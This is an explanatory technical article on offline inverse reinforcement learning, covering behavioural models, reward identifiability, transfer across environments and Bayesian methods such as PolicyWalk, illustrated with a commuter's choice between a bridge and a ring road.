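# Inferring rewards from recorded behaviour under uncertainty: Bayesian and robust inverse reinforcement learning

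## What does inferring a reward from recorded behaviour involve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the analyst starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. The agent whose behaviour was recorded, usually a person, is called the demonstrator.

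In the offline version of the problem, the analyst has only a fixed dataset. Examples in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) include physicians' treatment decisions, workers' choices between job offers, and expert pilots' helicopter flights. A finite dataset leaves the reward uncertain, and two families of methods address this. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to many candidate rewards. Robust methods look for conclusions or courses of action that remain acceptable even if the true reward is one of the less favourable candidates.

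Researchers study this problem partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. There is no obvious formula for a well-scrambled egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026) take from the robotics literature in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

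### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s (the dynamics of the environment), a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

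A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted total reward from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here E is the average over next states s′, weighted by their transition probabilities, and b runs over the actions available in s′. Since Q appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation for all states at once. It has exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

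The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A policy's expected discounted total reward is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ. So the reward a policy earns depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure d. In the standard offline set-up, as Kang defines it, the dataset is a sample of triples (s, a, s′), without rewards, whose state-action pairs come from the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

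A commuter's choice of route can be modelled as a small MDP. From home, the commuter can take a bridge or a ring road. The bridge is fast with probability p = 0.5 and jammed otherwise. A fast crossing gives reward r, while a jammed crossing and the ring road both give 0. The episode ends on arrival, so discounting has no effect, and the Q-values are p × r for the bridge and 0 for the ring road. With r = 2, the bridge has a Q-value of 1. An analyst who watches the commuter each day sees which road the commuter takes and, on bridge days, whether the traffic moved, but never sees r.

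### Copying the actions or recovering the reward

A simpler approach is to copy the behaviour in the log. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy with ordinary supervised learning, using each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as the output. It does not need to assume that the actions were any good. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list an early self-driving system from 1989 and a flight-simulator pilot from 1992 among its successes.

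Recovering the reward goes further than copying the behaviour, and it is useful because a reward can still apply when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function still applies. Suppose the city widens the bridge and p rises to 0.9. A clone trained on a commuter who took the bridge 73 per cent of the time would still take it 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who had correctly worked out that r = 2 and had a good model of how the commuter chooses would predict about 86 per cent. Economists want rewards for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data cannot directly show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that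 estimated car owners' preferences and then simulated the cut. They also cite field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. However, several rewards can fit the same record equally well, and they may predict different behaviour once the dynamics change.

If the environment will stay the same, the reward may not be needed. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes saved and tolls paid. A policy that accumulates the same expected discounted amount of each feature as the demonstrator then earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this matching to produce policies that perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that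 reward. Anyone who wants to know what a person values, rather than to perform a task as well as they do, still has to infer the reward.

### Three models of how a reward produces behaviour

To infer a reward from actions, the analyst must assume a rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, called a behavioural model. Three such models are standard.

**Optimality.** The demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q-value:

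π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b)

This assumption is brittle. Suppose the commuter takes the bridge on 73 mornings out of 100 and the ring road on the other 27. An optimal agent uses both roads only if they are equally good, which means r = 0 when p = 0.5. The analyst would have to conclude that someone who usually takes the bridge places no value on a fast crossing.

**Boltzmann rationality.** Better actions are likelier, but none is certain:

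π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. (Economists often use the same letter for the discount factor.) With β = 1 and r = 2, the commuter takes the bridge with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 73 per cent. At β = 0 the two roads are equally likely, at β = 3 the bridge gets 95 per cent, and as β grows without limit the rule approaches always choosing the better action. Under this rule, the 27 ring-road mornings no longer refute any reward, but they are evidence about the size of the gap in reward between the two roads, relative to the commuter's reliability.

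**Maximum causal entropy.** Here the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, where the bonus in each state is 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the solution for β = 1. For general β it reads:

π(a | s) = exp( β [Qsoft(s, a) − Vsoft(s)] )

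Vsoft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Qsoft(s, b))

Qsoft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Vsoft(s′) ]

The action rule has the same form as Boltzmann rationality but uses soft Q-values instead of ordinary ones. An ordinary Q-value assumes that the agent will choose perfectly from the next step on, which is odd if the agent is choosing imperfectly now. The soft Q-value replaces the maximum over future actions with a smoothed maximum, Vsoft, which accounts for later randomness and grows with the number of good options.

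The two rules both give 73 per cent for a single decision like the commuter's, but they differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose every road is worth 0, β = 1, there is no discounting, and the ring road later splits into two equally good branches, making three ways to work. A Boltzmann-rational commuter gives both roads a Q-value of 0, so takes the bridge half the time and each branch a quarter of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the ring road has a soft Q-value of log 2, and each of the three ways gets a third. Rawat and Rust call the first pattern label bias, because paths with fewer branches get more probability even when the total rewards are equal. Neither pattern is obviously closer to how people behave, but an analyst who assumes the wrong one will infer a preference for the bridge that doesn't exist, or miss a real one.

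Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when making them. Ordinary (Shannon) entropy, computed over whole trajectories, also counts the randomness of the environment, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it creates a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. The bridge is equally likely to be fast or jammed, which gives it log 2 (about 0.69) of Shannon entropy. Adding that to the bridge's value of 1 raises the predicted share of mornings on which the commuter takes the bridge from 73 to 84 per cent.

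### Origins and the link to econometrics

Control theorists and economists studied versions of this problem before computer scientists came to it separately. In control theory, Kalman posed the inverse optimal control problem in 1964, asking when a given control rule is optimal for some cost. In economics, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine. The aim was to demonstrate the nested fixed point algorithm, in which an outer loop tries candidate payoffs and an inner loop solves the whole decision problem for each one. This work helped to found the field of dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from sequences of choices. In computer science, Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended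 Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first formulated it in terms of MDPs and gave three algorithms for solving it.

The economists' model, dynamic discrete choice, is equivalent to one of the three models above. In it, the agent always takes the best action, but the payoff of each option includes a private shock that the analyst cannot see, such as the commuter's need to drop off a parcel near the ring road. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability that a given option is best is exactly the exponential formula. Kang proves that, with shocks of mean zero and unit scale, the model has the same soft Q-values and the same policy as maximum causal entropy with β = 1. The two models therefore predict the same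 distribution of recorded trajectories, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

The three readings explain the 27 ring-road mornings differently. On the economists' reading, the ring road was the right choice on those days, for reasons the analyst could not see. On the Boltzmann reading, taking it was a mistake. On the entropy reading, the commuter likes to vary the route for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why people should care about that. A navigation system that sent the commuter over the bridge every morning would be correcting errors if the Boltzmann reading is right, but overriding good reasons if the economists' reading is right. For a single decision like this one, all three readings fit the log equally well.

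### What a fixed dataset leaves unknown

Many IRL methods need more than a log of behaviour. Each round of the maximum causal entropy algorithm that Gleave and Toyer present starts from a guess at the reward, computes the policy that the guess implies, and compares the features this policy accumulates with those the demonstrator accumulated. The algorithm then adjusts the guess in the direction given by the difference. The demonstrator's features come straight from the data, but finding the policy's features requires either knowing the dynamics or running the policy in the environment.

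"Offline" takes both of these away. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines the setting, the dynamics are unknown and no further interaction is possible, so the analyst cannot explore behaviour that is absent from the demonstrations. The usual reason is practical. Interaction is often costly, risky or infeasible, as *BiCQL-ML* (2025) notes, and nobody would test a guess about physicians' priorities by treating patients according to it. The analyst also cannot go back to the demonstrator with questions. That leaves three things unknown at once: the reward, the dynamics and the demonstrator's competence. (The discount factor is a fourth in principle, but analysts often treat it as known.)

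There are three versions of the dynamics to distinguish. The true dynamics determine what happens, and in this example the bridge is fast half the time. The analyst's estimate comes from the log. If 40 of the 73 recorded crossings were fast, the estimate is 0.55. If the commuter had never used the bridge, the log would provide no estimate. This is a problem of coverage, the part of the state-action space that the dataset contains. The third version is the demonstrator's beliefs, or subjective dynamics. The commuter chooses according to how often they *think* the bridge is fast, and a bad first week may have left them too pessimistic about it. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines a rational agent as one that acts optimally on its own internal model of the task, which may differ from the actual task.

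Economists call the assumption that beliefs match the true dynamics "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust consider it a strong assumption and point out that methods that work directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the dynamics, still make it implicitly. More data would bring the analyst's estimate closer to the true dynamics in the situations the log covers, but it wouldn't make the commuter's beliefs more accurate.

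The demonstrator's competence is hard to determine for a similar reason, because the log records what the demonstrator did but not the standard for judging it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes as an input an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. This bound may be unknown in practice, in which case the paper treats it as a setting to tune. A larger bound allows for worse demonstrations, so more rewards count as compatible with the data.

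In the commuter example, the three unknowns cannot be separated using the log alone, because the ratio of bridge mornings to ring-road mornings depends only on the product of r, β and the believed chance of a fast crossing. If the commuter takes the bridge on 73 per cent of mornings, this product is 1, and all three of the following commuters would produce that share. A fairly reliable commuter (β = 1) who thinks the bridge is fast half the time must value a fast crossing at 2. An equally reliable commuter who expects a fast crossing only one day in four must value it at 4. If β is 2 and the believed chance is one half, the value is 1.

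## How much could unlimited demonstrations reveal about the reward?

Some of the uncertainty about a reward comes from having too few demonstrations, and it shrinks as more are recorded. The rest would remain even if the analyst knew exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) treats these as separate problems: estimating the policy from the recorded actions, and inferring the reward from the policy.

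Suppose the commuter follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and knows that the bridge is fast half the time, and the analyst knows all of this. If a jammed crossing is worth 0 and the commuter takes the bridge on 73 mornings out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the value of a fast crossing is about 1.2 to 3.0. Ten thousand mornings with the same share would narrow the interval to about 1.9 to 2.1.

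However, the analyst gets a single answer only by assuming that a jam is worth 0, the same as the ring road. Without that assumption, let x be the value of a fast crossing and y the value of a jammed one. A 73 per cent share implies only that 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. A commuter with x = 2 and y = 0 fits, and so does one with x = 1 and y = 1, who likes the bridge and doesn't mind jams. Both take the bridge equally often, so the analyst can't tell them apart however many mornings are recorded.

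### The feasible reward set

One response to this ambiguity is to report every reward that fits instead of choosing one. The feasible reward set contains all reward functions compatible with the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it for an optimal demonstrator as the set of rewards under which no policy earns more than the demonstrator's. In terms of occupancy measures, this definition is a list of linear inequalities, one for each rival policy π:

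Σ d_E(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a)

Here d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. If the demonstrator visits every state, there is an equivalent version that works state by state. A reward is feasible if some function V, which gives one number to each state, satisfies

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions the demonstrator takes.

Suppose the commuter takes the bridge every morning. The only constraint is then 0.5x + 0.5y ≥ 0, which half of all possible pairs (x, y) satisfy. A fast crossing could be worth 2 or 1,000, or it could be worth 5 and a jam −5. Both could be worth 0, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour. A reward of 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator did, and 0 for anything else, also fits any behaviour.

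For small problems, algorithms can estimate the feasible set from a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can do this efficiently for large or continuous state spaces without further assumptions, even when the reward and the dynamics are linear in known features. They propose scoring each reward by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy under it, instead of deciding whether it belongs to the feasible set. The score can also accommodate suboptimal demonstrators.

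### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Many rewards that fit the same behaviour differ in ways that make no practical difference as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) identify these differences exactly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as R(s, a, s′), so it can depend on the state an action leads to. For given dynamics and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

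Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward backwards or forwards in time. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. Suppose the ring road has a halfway point and there is no discounting. One commuter values each half of the drive at 0, while another values the first half at 1 and the second at −1. Both value the whole drive at 0, so they make the same choices.

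S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

E[R′(s, a, s′)] = E[R(s, a, s′)] for every s and a

When p = 0.5, the two commuters who value fast and jammed crossings at (2, 0) and (1, 1) differ in this way. The reward for an outcome that never happens can change by any amount.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Someone who values everything twice as much ranks policies in the same order.

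### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

An optimal demonstrator reveals which action is best but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also reveals the size of the gap, because the Boltzmann rule implies

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

If the commuter always takes the bridge, the recorded trips provide no evidence about whether the ring road is better than the ferry. If the commuter instead takes the bridge on 70 per cent of mornings, the ring road on 20 per cent and the ferry on 10 per cent, then with β = 1 the reward for the ring road is higher than the reward for the ferry by log 2, or about 0.69.

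These gaps say nothing about the overall level of the Q-values in each state. Cao and colleagues show what this leaves open under maximum causal entropy. The analyst can choose any value V(s) for each state, and exactly one reward will then reproduce the observed policy with those values:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Changing V is the same as potential shaping with Φ equal to minus the change. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy places only 30 independent constraints on them, three per state, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this ambiguity as present "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite problems to continuous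 states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely in situations that the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour and maximum causal entropy behaviour both determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The analyst can recover the reward's scale because doubling every reward makes the demonstrator visibly more consistent. Recovering the scale requires knowing β, since behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward.

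As a result, any reward that fits a noisy demonstrator ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the analyst recorded the behaviour. Optimal behaviour gives no such guarantee unless there is only one state with two actions. At best it identifies the set of optimal policies, and only if the demonstrator uses every action that is tied for best. A demonstrator who makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than one who never does, provided the mistakes follow the assumed formula.

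### Using the reward under new dynamics

The remaining ambiguity about the reward affects predictions when the dynamics change. After the city widens the bridge (p = 0.9), taking it is worth 1.8 to the commuter with rewards (2, 0), but still 1 to the commuter with rewards (1, 1). The first would take it on 86 per cent of mornings and the second on 73 per cent. An analyst with unlimited data from before the widening has no basis for choosing between these predictions.

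Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank policies identically, to 1, the maximum. For all three standard behavioural models, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart under new dynamics, however small the change. The same is true under a new discount factor, as long as the demonstrator's actions affect what happens next.

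This worst case covers all conceivable rewards and seems too pessimistic for small changes. If p rises to just 0.51, a large change in the prediction would require extreme tastes, such as valuing a fast crossing at −1,000 and a jam at 1,002. If the analyst can assume that both values lie between −3 and 3, the predicted share of bridge mornings stays between 72 and 74 per cent. At p = 0.9, the same assumption allows anything from 35 to 93 per cent. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) similarly restrict rewards to a bounded set and prove that, under certain conditions, a reward inferred from a single demonstrator transfers to small changes in the dynamics.

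### Observing the demonstrator in more than one environment

The most direct remedy is to watch the same commuter before and after the widening. The share of 73 per cent at p = 0.5 gives the equation 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. If the share at p = 0.9 is 86 per cent, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8, and the two equations give x = 2 and y = 0. If the share stays at 73 per cent, they give x = 1 and y = 1.

A different discount factor can help in a similar way. Suppose a commuter with γ = 0.9 gains 0.9 from the first half of the ring road and loses 1 on the second half, one step later. The loss is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the gain, so the commuter behaves like someone indifferent to both halves. A less patient commuter with the same tastes and γ = 0.5 would value the drive at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and would take it more often than the indifferent one.

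Cao and colleagues give the general condition for two environments with the same states and actions, and with a reward r(s, a) that is the same in both. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages over the next state under each environment's dynamics. Consider functions w and v that satisfy

w(s) − γ₁ E₁[w(s′)] = v(s) − γ₂ E₂[v(s′)] for every s and a

If this equation can hold only when w or v is constant, the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", and observing the demonstrator's policy in both determines the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the left side as a change to the reward that has no effect on behaviour in one environment, and the right side as a change that has no effect in the other. Identification fails if some change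 other than adding a constant has no effect on behaviour in either environment.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test builds a matrix from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors, with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to whether the actions differ enough in where they lead. The same condition determines whether a single demonstrator is enough when the reward is known to depend on the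 state alone.

Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of environments. This happens when part of the state, like the weather, changes regardless of the actions and the rest of the state. The commuter may love sunny mornings, but no choice of road brings more of them, so the commuter's choices cannot reveal this preference. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, where productivity rises and falls by itself, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, while full identification needed 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

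Predicting behaviour often doesn't require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition under which every reward that fits two environments produces optimal behaviour in a third. The investment model met this condition, as did a grid world with 400 states and a random wind. In the grid world, four demonstrators facing different wind patterns were enough to learn optimal behaviour under new patterns, and adding more didn't help. Similarly, observing the commuter at two values of p is enough to predict the choice of road at any other p, but not to tell whether the commuter enjoys travelling to work at all.

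Rolland and colleagues point out that one demonstrator who adapts to a changing environment provides the same information as different people in different environments, as long as the reward stays the same. An analyst with a fixed dataset can therefore learn much more about the reward from a log that happens to span the widening of the bridge than from an equally long log from before it.

These results assume that the analyst knows the policies exactly. With a finite log, two environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to give a useful estimate. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.51, and the analyst's estimate of the bridge's value at 0.51 is off by 0.01. The resulting error in x is 0.5, even though estimating the value that accurately would take about 50,000 mornings of data. If p rose to 0.9 instead, the same error in the value would shift x by only about 0.01.

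Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an extreme example with two states, where the demonstrator values being in one of them. Actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in a second, so the demonstrator acts nearly at random in both. The two environments pass the rank test, yet the true reward with its sign reversed fits both sets of behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, the reversed reward leads to poor behaviour. They therefore replace the rank test with the angles between the sets of reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged in each environment. Larger angles mean that fewer reward changes leave behaviour nearly unchanged in both.

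### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Because environments can differ in how much they reveal about the reward, the choice of environment matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid worlds that contain the same features in different layouts. A reward learned from unlimited feedback in the first world can fail in the second, but a reward taught in the second works in both.

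Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the analyst choose where to observe the demonstrator. In each round, the algorithm picks one environment from a finite list and observes m demonstrations there. It assumes a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with a known β and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. After a warm-up that goes through the environments in turn, it estimates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the weights, and picks the environment that is most informative about the weights it has learned least about.

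The authors measure success by the shortfall, which is how much worse the demonstrator would do, by their own standards, under a policy optimised for the inferred reward. After n rounds, if the warm-up took up at most half of them and m is not too large, the worst shortfall on the list is, with high probability, at most of order

d* × d_U / (n × m)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions in which the listed environments can reveal the weights, and d* is a related measure that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For simply taking the environments in turn, the corresponding bound has the length of the list in place of d_U, so choosing has a better guarantee when the list is long and many entries are redundant. For an environment outside the list, there is an additional error that depends on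 the directions no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

The experiments used simulated demonstrators. In one set, each list had 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and each method received 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments that were not on the list. In the "evenly diverse" lists, all environments differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the "unevenly diverse" lists, some were near-duplicates and others were very different from the rest.

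| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly diverse lists, most of the benefit came from seeing several environments, and choosing among them added little. On the unevenly diverse lists, choosing cut the shortfall by about a third compared with taking turns. With only one environment to learn from, inferring a reward did worse than copying the actions (bottom two rows), which counts against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies.

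In a second experiment, the list contained 100 mazes, each with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same shortfall after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

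The guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, but the version without one did at least as well in both experiments. The authors take this as a sign that their analysis is too cautious. A more serious limitation is that the simulated demonstrators followed the assumed behavioural model exactly, and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation.

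## How does Bayesian inference turn demonstrations into a distribution over rewards?

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward, whereas the feasible reward set treats all rewards that fit the demonstrations alike. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that reflects what seems plausible before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with the demonstrations to get the posterior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach. Most later methods keep its formulation and change how the posterior is computed.

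### Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

Let D be the record of states and actions. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a reward r:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

P(r) is the prior. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability of the record if r were the true reward. P(D) is the average likelihood over all rewards, weighted by the prior. Apart from the chance of starting in the first state, the likelihood is a product of two parts, one for the demonstrator's choices and one for what the environment did next:

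P(D | r) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, r) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

If the analyst knows the dynamics, the second part is the same number for every candidate reward, because traffic on the bridge doesn't depend on what the commuter wants. That number multiplies both P(D | r) and P(D), so it cancels. With the Boltzmann rule for the choices, this leaves

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) Πₜ exp(β Q_r(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_r(sₜ, b))

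where Q_r is the Q-value under reward r, and "∝" means that the analyst computes the right side for every reward and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a fast crossing is worth 2, 0 or −2 to the commuter, and the analyst initially considers these values equally likely. As before, a jam and the ring road are worth 0, the bridge is fast half the time, and β = 1. The commuter then takes the bridge on 8 mornings out of 10.

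| Value of a fast crossing | Prior | Chance of choosing the bridge | Likelihood of the ten choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.005901 | 0.856 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.000977 | 0.142 |
| −2 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.000015 | 0.002 |

For the first row, the likelihood is 0.731⁸ × 0.269². Ten mornings almost rule out a dislike of the bridge, but they leave a one-in-seven chance that the commuter is indifferent and happened to take the bridge more often. Averaging over the posterior gives a 70 per cent chance that the commuter takes the bridge tomorrow, compared with 73 per cent if the analyst were certain that r = 2. If the city widens the bridge (p = 0.9), the averaged prediction rises to 81 per cent.

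The number of fast crossings among the eight doesn't affect this posterior. The dynamics still matter because they determine the Q-values. An analyst who believed that the bridge was fast only one day in four would get posterior probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04 from the same ten mornings. When the analyst doesn't know the dynamics, the second part of the likelihood no longer cancels, and a full Bayesian treatment has to infer the reward and the dynamics together.

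An analyst who needs a single policy can use the average reward under the posterior, which is 1.71 for a fast crossing. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average reward also has the highest expected return over the posterior. This is because, for fixed dynamics, a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward.

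### What the prior does where the data are silent

The data mostly determined the posterior in the table, but they can't do so for features of the reward that behaviour doesn't reveal. Let x again be the value of a fast crossing and y the value of a jammed one, and suppose we know from unlimited data that 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. If x and y are independent in the analyst's prior, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then the posterior for x has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. Observing more mornings won't narrow it, because the difference between x and y keeps exactly the distribution it had in the prior.

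This affects predictions as soon as the dynamics change. After the widening, the 95 per cent interval for the share of bridge mornings runs from 23 to 96 per cent. With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, it would run from 47 to 89 per cent. Two analysts with the same unlimited data can therefore report very different uncertainty, and they cannot use the data to determine which is right. A prior can also exclude the true reward. If a fast crossing is really worth 4 and the analyst considers only 2, 0 and −2, enough data will make the analyst certain that it is worth 2.

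Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the problem. A uniform distribution over a bounded range suits an analyst with no particular expectations. A normal distribution, or a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak), suits problems where most states matter little. A Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range suits tasks with a few valuable goals. They also tested priors on simulated adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. States in these games that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, tend to have related rewards. With a prior that linked such states, they recovered the rewards much more accurately than with the uniform and normal priors.

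### PolicyWalk: sampling from the posterior

The commuter's posterior takes three multiplications to compute, but a problem with hundreds of states, each with its own reward, has too many combinations of rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move through the possible rewards and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rewards visited serve as samples from the posterior.

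The PolicyWalk algorithm starts from a random reward on a grid of possible rewards and finds the best policy for it. It then picks a neighbouring reward and checks whether the current policy is still the best. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the reward has barely changed. It always moves to the new reward if the posterior is higher there, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. Because it uses only this ratio, it never has to compute P(D).

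In randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of PolicyWalk's samples was closer to the true reward than the reward estimated by Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and it led to better policies. In a 16-state problem, the samples also resembled the set of rewards that would have produced the observed behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior on N states, the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly with N². The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards, but with β fixed, tiny rewards imply a demonstrator who chooses almost at random. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance for large problems with a competent demonstrator. Each step can also take a lot of computation, because the algorithm may have to solve the decision problem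 again.

### Settling for a single best estimate

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed finding only the reward with the highest posterior probability, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. An algorithm can find it by gradient ascent on the posterior, which takes far fewer steps than sampling. They also showed that several earlier methods, including maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL, are equivalent to MAP estimation with particular likelihoods and priors.

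They also argued that the posterior mean can be misleading, because it averages in rewards that contradict the behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states in which one action tends to move right and the other returns to the start. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, and the demonstrator always heads right. When rewards are restricted to between 0 and 1, the best policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action in the leftmost state, while the best policy for the MAP estimate matches the demonstrator's in every state.

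The result about average rewards concerns performance over the whole posterior, whereas the chain has one fixed true reward, so this example doesn't contradict it. The example is also unfavourable to averaging because the true rewards lie at or near the edges of the allowed range, so any average must overstate the reward at the left end or understate it at the right end.

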